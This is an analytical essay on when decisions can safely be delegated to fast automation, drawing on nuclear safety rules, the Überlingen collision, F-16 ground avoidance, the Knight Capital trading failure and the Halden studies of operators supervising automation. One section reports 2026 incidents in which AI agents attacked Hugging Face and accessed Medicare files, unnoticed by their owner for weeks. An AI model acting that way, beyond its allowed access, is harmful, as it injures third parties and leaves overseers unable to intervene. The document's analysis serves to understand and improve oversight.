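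At Salem, engineers could provide an earlier warning by installing a larger tank or setting an alarm at a higher water level. In the fighter, a warning ten seconds before the point of no return would also sound during many ordinary low flights, and pilots would learn to ignore it. The case for full delegation is therefore strongest when nobody can reliably recognize the danger until too little time is left for a person to act.

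### Automatic protection in nuclear power stations

A reactor's protection system continuously measures quantities such as pressure and temperature. If one of them passes a set limit, the system acts without waiting for an operator's approval. It shuts the reactor down by inserting rods that stop the chain reaction within seconds, and it may also start the emergency cooling.

The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects automatic systems to handle any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. Under the principles in its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), these systems should keep the plant safe for that long without any human action. Operators may start a safety system themselves, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct safety action.

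Operators can therefore shut the reactor down but cannot cancel an automatic shutdown. This makes sense because a needless shutdown only loses some electricity, whereas cancelling a necessary one could damage the reactor core. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling water began flowing automatically, but operators cut it back because they wrongly believed that the reactor held too much water, and the core then partly melted.

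A rule that gives operators 30 minutes to act depends on when the count starts. Britain's ONR counts from when the operator becomes aware of the problem, while the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that caused it. Suppose a fault begins at noon, the first alarm sounds at 12:10, and an operator must act by 12:35. The design meets the European rule because the deadline is 35 minutes after the fault began, but it fails the British rule because the operator has only 25 minutes after the alarm. When a fault is invisible at first, the British count is a better measure of the time the operator has to act.

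The figure of 30 minutes is a cautious design assumption. It does not mean that operators can do nothing useful sooner. The ONR allows owners of simpler plants to argue that it should not apply to them, and it uses realistic estimates instead when it assesses overall risk or severe accidents. It also quotes guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that gives 60 minutes as an example for work outside the control room, where people have to walk to the equipment. (The ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition of the principles, is out for consultation.)

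American engineers developed a more detailed method, which *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes from a draft standard. The designer first calculates how long after a fault the plant would exceed a safety limit. From this she subtracts the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment needs to take effect. She then sets aside a period in which the plant must rely only on automatic systems. This period is longer for rare and severe events, because the operators need to recover from the shock and work out what has happened. She also allows at least 45 seconds for each manual step. If this period and the manual steps do not fit in the remaining time, the function has to be automatic.

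The method became a formal standard, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984). Its current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), covers how plants should calculate, validate and track the time allowed for manual actions.

There was little evidence for the exact numbers. Beare and colleagues found that 24 crews in a simulator generally responded within the intervals the draft allowed, but doubted its assumption that operators finish thinking before they act. Operators often respond to a symptom at once and use the plant's reaction to help diagnose the fault. In 1995 an NRC advisory committee opposed using a later edition to settle the regulator's own question about automation, because the committee could not review that edition's technical basis.

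In 1982, the NRC estimated how much safety more automation would add. According to its *Item B-17*, the analysts assumed that automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators would fail once in 100 demands during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. Under these assumptions, automating an early action would reduce failures a hundredfold, but the analysts warned that the uncertainties were very large.

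The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, judging that better training, better emergency procedures and safety studies of each plant had dealt with the concern. It was already stricter about the functions that keep a reactor within its safety limits. For those functions, the 1997 NRC notice states that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection."

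### Collision avoidance in the air

Airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and calculates whether a collision is imminent. If so, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so they delegate only the choice of direction to the system.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations and noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev's pilots to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems told the Tupolev's pilots to climb and the Boeing's pilots to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed the system, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended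 and collided 36 seconds after the systems' first commands, killing all 71 people on board.

If the controller had said nothing more, or if the Tupolev's crew had obeyed the system, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. The controller could not see what the systems had told the pilots, and he had no time to find out. His instruction was reasonable given what he knew, but it made the outcome worse. Überlingen is strong evidence that a second decision-maker can cause a disaster that would otherwise have been avoided.

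However, the accident does not show that the crew was just too slow. The co-pilot of the Tupolev pointed out that the system was commanding a climb, so at least one person had noticed the contradiction. The German investigators found that the rules on which command to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller disagrees. People settled the conflict years before the next emergency, when they had time to think, as supporters of delegation recommend.

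The system also failed to reverse its commands when the Tupolev descended, although telling the Boeing to climb might have prevented the collision. Engineers later changed the software to detect more of these cases. Airbus has also enabled the autopilot to fly the avoidance manoeuvre, which removes the pilot's delay but makes the software's quality even more important.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the American F-16 fighter goes further, because it takes the controls without the pilot's approval. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. One was a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn. He could not have used a veto, and he would have died if the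 system had needed his approval.

The designers gave this system a lower priority than the pilot in normal flight. It waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft recovers, whereas it would hit the ground if the system needed the pilot's consent. Designers can therefore delegate the default fully to a system and still leave people some power to intervene.

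### Whether adding a person improves the decision

Even when a person has time to veto a machine's actions, her vetoes help only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 emergencies and makes one mistake, the failure rate that the American analysts assumed in 1982. A supervisor who catches that mistake in time but wrongly cancels one in every 1,000 correct actions would prevent one failure and cause about ten.

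If the machine is wrong 100 times in 10,000, the same supervisor prevents 100 failures and again causes about ten. The argument against a veto therefore depends on the machine being very reliable, and somebody has to establish this independently of the machine's own record of success. The argument also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrongly cancelled action did little harm but a mistake by the machine killed someone, the supervisor could be worth having even in the first case.

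Experiments suggest that people sometimes misjudge when to overrule an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with money depending on accuracy. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. This tendency is called algorithm aversion.

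Other studies have found the opposite. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The pilots and students who followed faulty automated aids also seem to be evidence against a general aversion. These results are consistent if people's reliance on a machine depends heavily on the task and on what they have recently seen, and only weakly on the machine's accuracy. A supervisor might then approve an error, read about it afterward, and wrongly cancel a correct action as a result.

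*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and better than either alone when the person was better than the AI.

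These results support leaving people out of some decisions, but only where the machine is known to be better. Most of the experiments gave people ordinary amounts of time, so they are weak evidence about fast decisions. They also measured average performance, which gives little weight to rare but severe mistakes. A person who slightly lowers the average may still be valuable if she prevents one catastrophe, although that benefit is difficult to measure in an experiment with a few hundred trials.

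### Knight Capital and the cost of a fast mistake

In the examples so far, the machine was mostly right and people caused the delay. In other cases the fast automation was at fault, as with the software on the Boeing 737 MAX. A failure at Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, shows how quickly such a mistake can grow when nothing limits it.

On 1 August 2012, Knight's automated system for sending orders to stock exchanges received 212 small orders from customers. Over the next 45 minutes it sent millions of orders to fill them. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Knight eventually lost more than $460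 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute the system was out of control.

The cause was an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its computers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades, which determined when the function stopped, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software used a signal that had once activated the old function. When orders with that signal reached the eighth server, it began sending orders without counting how many it had already filled.

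From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and described it as disabled. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so nobody knew there was a problem to investigate.

Within minutes of the start of trading, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring program did not show the account's limit or send automatic alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

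They then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but this made it worse because those servers began to run the old function too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and it tried to find the cause while the system kept trading.

Knight's staff could have stopped the system without understanding the fault. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, and each further minute spent looking for the cause would have added another $10 million. Stopping the system took far less time than repairing it, so a rule to stop it first would have removed most of the time to understand from the formula.

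An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they had built up at a constant rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted that quickly, so supporters of delegation can reasonably say that Knight had too little of the right kind of automation.

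This defence is only partly successful, because leaving people out of fast decisions is unsafe unless they take the time to check the system well. An automatic limit would have stopped the trades, but an automatic trading system caused them, and the same organization would have had to write, install and maintain both. The SEC found that Knight had reviewed its controls without considering what would happen if its order system malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not consider more broadly how to prevent erroneous orders.

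Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The case was the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### AI agents and actions discovered weeks later

Speed is also a common argument for letting AI agents work without approval for each step. An agent may take hundreds of steps while a supervisor reads the first few, so waiting for approval would make it much less useful. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an international scientific assessment which found that failures of AI agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene.

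In two incidents in 2026, however, the main delay was in finding out that an agent had acted at all. In one, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The other delay was longer. SBS News reported that an agent gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI did.

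An approval step of a few seconds might have been impractical in either case, but the limits of human reaction did not cause delays of seven days and twelve weeks. The attack on Hugging Face lasted up to three days. A person clearly alerted on the first day would have had time to stop the agents, even if she could not have prevented their first action. Stopping the agent later could not undo its access to the Medicare files, but earlier notice would have let the government check what had happened and protect anyone affected.

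These incidents therefore give little support to the argument that people should be left out because they are too slow. The systems' owners did not know what the systems were doing, and a faster supervisor could not have corrected that. People can delegate each step to an agent and still require its owner to detect unexpected actions within minutes and report them to the people affected.

### Which functions are safe to delegate completely

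The successful systems have narrow functions. An automatic shutdown system checks whether a few measurements have passed their limits and can respond in only one way, so engineers can test a large share of the situations it will meet. An F-16's ground avoidance system has a harder task, but it acts for only a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. Knight's system could trade many stocks in almost any quantity, and nothing required it to stop.

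A narrow function is not enough to justify leaving people out of a decision, though. The software on the 737 MAX had a narrow function, but it relied on a single sensor. The function of an AI agent with internet access is far from narrow, because nobody can list beforehand everything it might do.

Successful systems also move towards a state that people already know to be safe. A reactor shuts down with its cooling running, and a trading system disconnects from the market with a limited position. A shut-down reactor still produces heat, so it needs equipment and attention, but the operators have time to think. Two converging airliners cannot stop in the air, so the nearest equivalent is enough vertical distance between them, and both crews must follow the same plan to achieve it.

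A system that has a safe state should enter it automatically when its own behaviour exceeds a limit. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their system at any time, but they had to make that decision in the middle of a crisis. If no safe state exists, a fast machine can only choose between risky actions, and its designers need much stronger evidence that it will choose well.

Independent testing matters because people cannot check each of a fast system's decisions as it happens. Someone other than the designer should try to make the system fail, including with broken sensors, missing software and conflicting commands. The American advisory committee applied the same principle to rules when it refused to rely on a standard whose technical basis it could not examine. The principle is harder to apply to AI agents. Reid and colleagues note that agents do best in fields such as programming,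 where software can check the results quickly, and struggle most where checking takes expert judgement or where early errors build up over a long task.

Testing also has to continue after the system enters service, because its maintainers may change it. Knight moved the counting function seven years before the failure and carried out the incomplete installation a few days before. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have found the server Knight had missed. A colleague could have made that check slowly, while the market was closed.

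## Whether trained crews lose track of automation: evidence from nuclear control rooms

Operators may have no part in a reactor's automatic shutdown, but they supervise a good deal of slower automation. One example is a computerized procedure, a program that leads a control-room crew through a written procedure and checks the plant's readings at each step. Some versions also operate the valves. If the program makes a mistake, the crew usually has minutes to notice it.

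Students in laboratory studies often miss mistakes made by automated systems, and researchers disagree about whether licensed operators do too. The main evidence that operators may not miss them comes from Halden in Norway, where a research programme tests professional crews in a simulated control room.

### The lumberjack effect

The dispute is about the lumberjack effect, the hypothesis that more automation improves routine performance but worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. Surgeons with a highly automated version should work faster and more accurately than surgeons with a simpler one, but should do worse than them if both versions fail.

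The usual explanation is that people lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who only watch a machine select actions can stop following the information they would have to follow if they chose the actions themselves, and then they lack it when the machine stops.

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the hypothesis with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. For example, an experiment might compare manual work, a program that recommends an action and a program that carries it out. The researchers ranked the three by degree of automation and again by performance, giving two conditions the same performance rank if the experiment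 had found no statistically significant difference between them. They then calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from +1, if performance improved with every increase in automation, to −1, if it fell every time.

While the automation worked, the average performance score was +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine. Situation awareness also declined with more automation (−0.29), although this result barely reached statistical significance. Workload tended to fall, but it rose in two experiments.

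The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond interpreting information to choosing the action. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. The average score in those two was −0.90, which is a reason to study the boundary but not a reliable estimate of the harm.

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four. In one, military personnel did a task outside their specialty, and in another they controlled imaginary future drones. The third tested air traffic controllers, and the fourth tested airline pilots. Of these four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how well people did the task by hand after a breakdown, and that experiment's score was zero. The meta-analysis therefore contained no evidence that more automation makes breakdowns worse for professionals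 at their own work.

It contained little evidence against the idea either. Small experiments rarely produce statistically significant differences, and this method counts every insignificant difference as a tie. One of the military experiments had six participants in total, and the other had three in each condition. Experiments of that size could produce a score of zero even if the effect were large.

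### Four studies at Halden and in France

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning looked for better evidence in older simulator studies. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes how they reanalysed four of those studies and gradually lost faith in the hypothesis.

In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and did basic monitoring, and the operators helped when something failed. They had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so they could easily have lost track of what it was doing. A process expert watched and pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. The researchers combined these records with performance scores, measures of situation awareness, video and interviews, and searched them for unusually poor results.

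This search left 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop, compared with 127 in which they were not. Specialists then examined the 17 in detail. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

The study is useful because it looked for the problem in several kinds of data, but it had no comparison group working with less automation. A search for unusual results can also miss a loss that affects every crew about equally. If all the operators were slightly slower than they would have been at manual work, none would have stood out.

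The 1998 study used six realistic scenarios. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified each as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm these judgements from the simulator's records of how many automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how often operators had stepped in to replace them. They tried many formulas and found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

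Suppose an automatic controller runs for 50 minutes in one scenario while the operators take 30 quick actions. In another, automatic programs take 40 quick actions while an operator spends half an hour adjusting a single valve. The first scenario is more automated when measured by time, but the second is more automated when measured by the number of actions.

Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether the degree of automation has any basis in real work. Their result casts doubt on attempts to give a whole plant or shift a single automation score. It casts much less doubt on comparisons in which crews do the same task with and without a program that chooses the next step, because everyone can agree which version is more automated.

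Researchers made roughly that comparison in two experiments with computerized procedures in 2002. The first used a simulator belonging to EDF, the French electricity company. Participants worked alone with different degrees of procedure automation, and the reported statistics fit a design with six people each using three versions. Participants did routine work more efficiently with the automated procedures, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on how they dealt with failures, their situation awareness or their workload.

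This is weak evidence about crews, because Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants as licensed operators in one comparison but as mostly engineers elsewhere, and nobody had to use the computerized procedures. They also considered whether the study used too little automation to produce the lumberjack effect. Supporters of the effect allow that the harm may not increase until automation reaches some threshold. They may be right, but unless they say beforehand where the threshold lies, they can explain away any experiment that finds no harm.

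The second experiment, at Halden, is the main evidence in the dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analyzed it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight crews of licensed operators each worked through four scenarios, one with manual procedures and three with increasing degrees of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson described the scenarios more fully in a later rejoinder to their critics.

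Each began with a test of the valves that release excess pressure from the reactor. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves controlled by them had closed. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to stop the leak by closing a second valve, called a block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a steam leak or a failed pump, then brought the relief valves into use again. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically and the faulty valve opened again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to keep the reactor from losing coolant.

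More automation made no statistically significant difference to how quickly or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness scores improved as automation increased, which is the opposite of the lumberjack effect. But the operators reported more difficulty with the more automated procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that, in realistically complex work, researchers have found "no reliable pattern" linking the degree of automation to performance, workload or awareness.

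### Whether the second experiment was a fair test

Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms. They objected that the valve had failed but the procedure program had not. Such a program may well help crews respond to faults in the plant, but that does not show how they would cope if the program itself broke down or gave wrong advice.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve did disable the program by preventing it from going on to the next step. Mica Endsley, whose experiments are among the 18 in the meta-analysis, agreed with them that many real automation failures are like this, though she criticized the Halden work on other grounds in 2024. But a program that stops gives the crew a visible sign of trouble. The operators also had no wrong advice to follow, so they could not make a commission error. The experiment therefore tested one fairly obvious kind of failure,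 and Wickens and colleagues are right that it cannot rule out harm from other kinds.

The measure of situation awareness is harder to defend. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings matched experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Researchers more commonly interrupt the simulation and ask operators for current values. Endsley added that a questionnaire at the end may capture what operators worked out late in the scenario.

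Skraaning and Jamieson replied that no measure of awareness has been adequately validated for this kind of work. They had designed theirs to avoid interrupting the crews and to be a cheaper successor to an eye-tracking measure. In two studies, the eye-tracking measure had correlated moderately with a questionnaire that required interruptions. They also argued that operators could easily remember the valve because it had caused them trouble throughout the scenario.

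This reply shows that the questionnaire was a reasonable compromise, but the correlations support only the eye-tracking measure it replaced. More importantly, a rating made afterwards cannot show when the crew learned that the valve was open. Two crews could give identical answers even if one noticed the leak after 20 seconds and the other after ten minutes. The improvement in the scores may be real, but it is poor evidence that the crews kept track of the plant as events unfolded.

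Wickens and colleagues also thought that the operators' own reports deserved more weight, because the operators were asked directly about being out of the loop. Skraaning and Jamieson suggested that the operators may only have disliked an unfamiliar program. Caution is justified because people are often wrong about their own monitoring, as were the airline pilots who remembered warning signs that the simulator had never shown. The reports are better evidence that the automated procedures were awkward to use than that they impaired performance.

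With only eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered this criticism by adding comparable data from two more scenarios. They calculated a 94% chance of detecting an effect in the larger set, but the differences in response time and performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). The 94% figure depends on the effect size they assumed, but the results make a large difference in average performance unlikely.

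Averages from a small experiment cannot rule out a rare but complete failure, which would matter a great deal in a power station. If a certain degree of automation caused one crew in 20 to lose track completely, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that none of the eight crews in an experiment would do so.

Repeating the same kind of fault four times with every crew also made it less surprising. Endsley argued that after the first stuck valve, operators would expect another. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the task stayed difficult because many crews did not learn the solution. Some found the block valve late and some never did. That is a good answer to the charge that the task became too easy, but a crew can expect a fault and still find it difficult. Only the first encounter could catch a crew unprepared. If those first encounters were spread evenly over the four versions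 of the procedure, about two crews met the fault unprepared in each version.

The last of the five criticisms was that nobody had measured routine performance, which Wickens and colleagues wanted as a baseline for comparing how far performance falls when automation fails. Suppose crews using manual procedures score 80 in routine work and 60 after a failure, while crews using automated procedures score 95 and 60. Performance falls further with automated procedures, by 35 points instead of 20, but both groups handle the failure equally well. For safety, the score after the failure matters more than the size of the fall, and the Halden researchers compared those scores across degrees of automation. The missing baseline prevented them from testing whether automation helped in routine work, but it does not explain why they found no harm.

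Endsley made two further objections, which Skraaning and Jamieson answered convincingly. She wrote that the crews had no competing tasks, but they had to watch the rest of the plant and deal with several problems at once. She also noted that the margins of error around the awareness scores overlapped. Such overlap is a poor guide to whether conditions differ when the same people work under all of them. Suppose one crew takes ten minutes with manual procedures and nine with automated ones, while a slower crew takes 20 and 19. The two sets of times overlap almost completely, even though each crew was one minute faster with automation.

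Skraaning and Jamieson have a more basic disagreement with Endsley about what the hypothesis claims. They treat the lumberjack effect as a universal prediction, so a few good experiments that don't find the effect should count against it. Endsley treats it as a claim about probability, because competing tasks, displays and training all change the risk. Her version is more plausible, but it needs to specify when the risk should be high. Otherwise its supporters can attribute every failure to find the effect to some favourable condition.

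The Halden experiment gives designers good reason not to assume that each increase in automation will make a trained crew noticeably worse at handling a plant fault, but it is not evidence that the same crew can be trusted to catch a program that is wrong.

### When the aid gives wrong information

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) tested that second situation by asking 27 airline pilots to fly simulated approaches on which ice built up on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for different responses. One group had no aid, another had a display showing where the ice was, and a third had a display showing what to do. Both displays helped when the information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots without one, and those shown what to do did worst.

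This pattern matches the lumberjack effect, and it appeared in professionals doing familiar work. It also fits the suggestion that harm increases when automation chooses the action. Jamieson and Skraaning's table of experiments with non-student participants lists only the benefit to these pilots' routine performance. They took the figures from the meta-analysis, whose measure of failure covered people resuming a task by hand after a complete breakdown, but not people given wrong advice. The table therefore makes the evidence from professionals look more favourable to automation than it is.

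Pilots deciding within seconds may be easier to mislead than a control-room crew with time to look around. In *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020), the head of the Halden programme describes an experiment closer to the control-room case. The researchers used a computerized procedure that marked each step with a green tick if the plant met the required condition and a red cross if it did not. They made some of the marks wrong.

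Unlicensed operators tested at a training centre noticed the false crosses but missed the false ticks. A false cross blocks the procedure and gives the operator a reason to look at the reading, whereas a false tick lets the work continue. The problem did not appear in a follow-up at a power station's training simulator, because the crew checked everything, as the station's rules required and as they had been trained to do.

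Bye gives no sample sizes, and the two groups differed in training, teamwork and workplace rules, so the comparison cannot show which of these protected the crew. It does suggest that professional crews may resist false information when their job requires them to check independently, and not simply because they are experts. That would reconcile much of the evidence, since the airline pilots in earlier experiments were also experts and still followed false messages.

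Bye cites research in which crews closely checked computerized procedures, and the confirmation steps added to the shift supervisor's workload. He asks whether crews could keep this up in a more complex situation. Their checking might be least reliable when several faults occur together, which is when they would most need it.

Teamwork may be another protection that laboratory experiments leave out. In an earlier Halden study that Bye describes, researchers rated how well crews reasoned together while diagnosing an accident. Crews with better ratings were faster in complicated scenarios (a correlation of −0.60), but the ratings had no relation to the time a crew needed in standard ones. Students tested alone have no colleagues to question a reading or distract them.

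### What operators could see at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Endsley argued more broadly that real accidents prove the problem exists outside laboratories. She attributed 58% of the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron had documented to operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that trained people can lose track, but not how often they do so or whether less automation would have helped, because the list leaves out flights on which a crew noticed the problem in time.

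The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 shows how hard it is to attribute a nuclear accident to inattention. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the controls signaled the valve to close, and the operators reasonably took this to mean that it had closed. No instrument showed the valve's actual position. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators expected some heat. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the block valve and stopped the loss of coolant.

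The Halden crews in 2002 faced almost the same fault as the crew at Three Mile Island and needed the same remedy. But their scenario began with a test that showed them the valve sticking, whereas the indicator at Three Mile Island suggested the opposite. Some Halden crews still found the remedy late or not at all, so the delay at Three Mile Island does not prove that the crew there, which lacked this information, was careless.

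At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the operators had even less information, because the tsunami cut off power to the control room's instruments as well as to the plant's equipment. With their displays dark, the Unit 1 crew could not tell whether the reactor's emergency cooling was still working or when it stopped, however carefully they watched.

Skraaning and Jamieson cite an analysis of Fukushima by the psychologist Emilie Roth, who argued that interactions between automatic components and their logic led to different outcomes at similar reactors struck by the same disaster. The order of events could matter as much as the events themselves. An operator who knows what each device normally does may still be unable to predict what will happen when several lose power at slightly different times.

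Both accidents support the view that competent people can be unable to tell what state a machine is in. They are poor evidence for the lumberjack effect, because neither lets us compare crews that had more automation with crews that had less. At Three Mile Island, a simple light misled the operators, and a plain indicator of the valve's position would have helped them more than any change in the amount of automation.

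### Newer simulator studies

Later work has focused less on whether more automation is worse in general. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two experiments with a simulated emergency procedure. Participants acted as reactor operators in crews of three. In one arrangement the automation waited for their consent before acting, and in the other it acted unless they objected.

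The second arrangement did not reliably reduce workload. Participants sometimes felt more hurried, especially in simple tasks, perhaps because they had limited time to object. They responded faster in some tasks but not in others. Their trust in the automation did not differ between the arrangements. Participants who initially expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance.

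These results weaken the part of the lumberjack effect that concerns routine work, which people should find easier with automation. They are less informative about rare failures because the research focused on workload, trust and performance in emergency tasks. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of the same researchers, also studied workload with two degrees of automation in a computerized emergency procedure.

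In earlier experiments at the same facility, researchers reduced the number of controls on the panels by 43%. Novices could then do simple checking and detection tasks, with a workload similar to that of trained operators. This supports using novices, such as students, in place of operators to study simple steps, but not to study the diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault, for which operators draw on years of knowledge about how a plant behaves.

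Halden's researchers now study what they call systemic automation failures, in which the automation works as its designers intended but the result is harmful. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes scenarios in which the automation of a small modular reactor, a compact nuclear plant, masks a fault from the operator, keeps working toward its usual goal when the plant can no longer support it, or works against another automatic system. IFE's programme for a May 2025 meeting, *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2024), includes a presentation on the second experiment in this series.

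Scenarios like these resemble the Boeing 737 MAX case much more than a procedure that halts at a stuck valve does. But the researchers test operators one at a time, on equipment smaller than a full control room, so a crew might still catch a hidden fault that a lone operator misses. If lone operators do notice the fault, that will be stronger evidence against the lumberjack effect than the 2002 result, because the automation will have helped them less.

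### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A fair test would give licensed crews the same work with different degrees of automation and make the automation itself fail. Some crews would see a program stop, as in 2002, and others would see a false tick that an ordinary plant instrument contradicts. Each crew should face only one failure, after enough routine work to stop expecting it, because a second failure would be hard to make surprising. The crews would need other duties throughout, and the researchers would also measure their routine performance.

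The most important things to measure would be when operators first suspected a fault, when they understood it, and whether they acted before it was too late. Researchers could establish this from recordings of what operators looked at, said and did. A questionnaire afterwards could add the operators' own account but could not replace the recordings. Supporters and critics of the lumberjack effect should also agree beforehand how large a difference would count as evidence for it, so that neither side could reinterpret a disappointing result.

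Such an experiment would need many crews. Suppose 90% of crews notice a false tick with little automation and 60% with a lot. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference, the researchers would need about 64 crews, 32 in each group. According to the NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, one licensed crew took part in studies at the Halden simulator in 2022 and seven in 2023. At the 2023 rate, the experiment would take about nine years.

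Power stations could make it much faster by including the test in their crews' regular training on their own simulators. The crews would then work under their station's normal rules, which Bye's comparison suggests may matter as much as the automation. Researchers would have to record those rules carefully, because the same program could produce opposite results at a station where crews must check every tick and at one where they need not.

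## Whether delegation can be reversed

A control-room crew that catches a false tick can usually carry on without the program, because the valves still have switches and the operators still know the procedure. Taking a decision back from a machine is not always this easy. The machine may already have done something irreversible, the staff may have forgotten how to do the work, or the organisation may be unable to run without the machine.

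### Acts, skills and organisations

Suppose a company hands its payroll to a program. In March the program pays one employee 200 pounds too much and emails everyone's salary to the whole staff. The company can deduct the 200 pounds in April, but it can't make people forget what their colleagues earn.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that AI agents may delete files, make unauthorised payments or publish private data. A backup restores the file and a cooperative bank may return the payment, but publication is usually final. Whether an act can be reversed therefore depends partly on precautions people took beforehand. Somebody will notice an email to the whole staff within minutes, whereas OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn that an agent had gained access to Medicare files. The company can compensate the people it harmed, but it cannot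 undo a disclosure.

The payroll clerks have not worked out anyone's sick pay by hand for five years and have begun to forget the rules. Unless the company tests them, it won't find this out until the program fails. A clerk who still remembers the rules can retrain the others in a few weeks, but if everyone who knew them has retired, the company has to hire somebody from outside, and there may be few candidates if its competitors all use similar programs.

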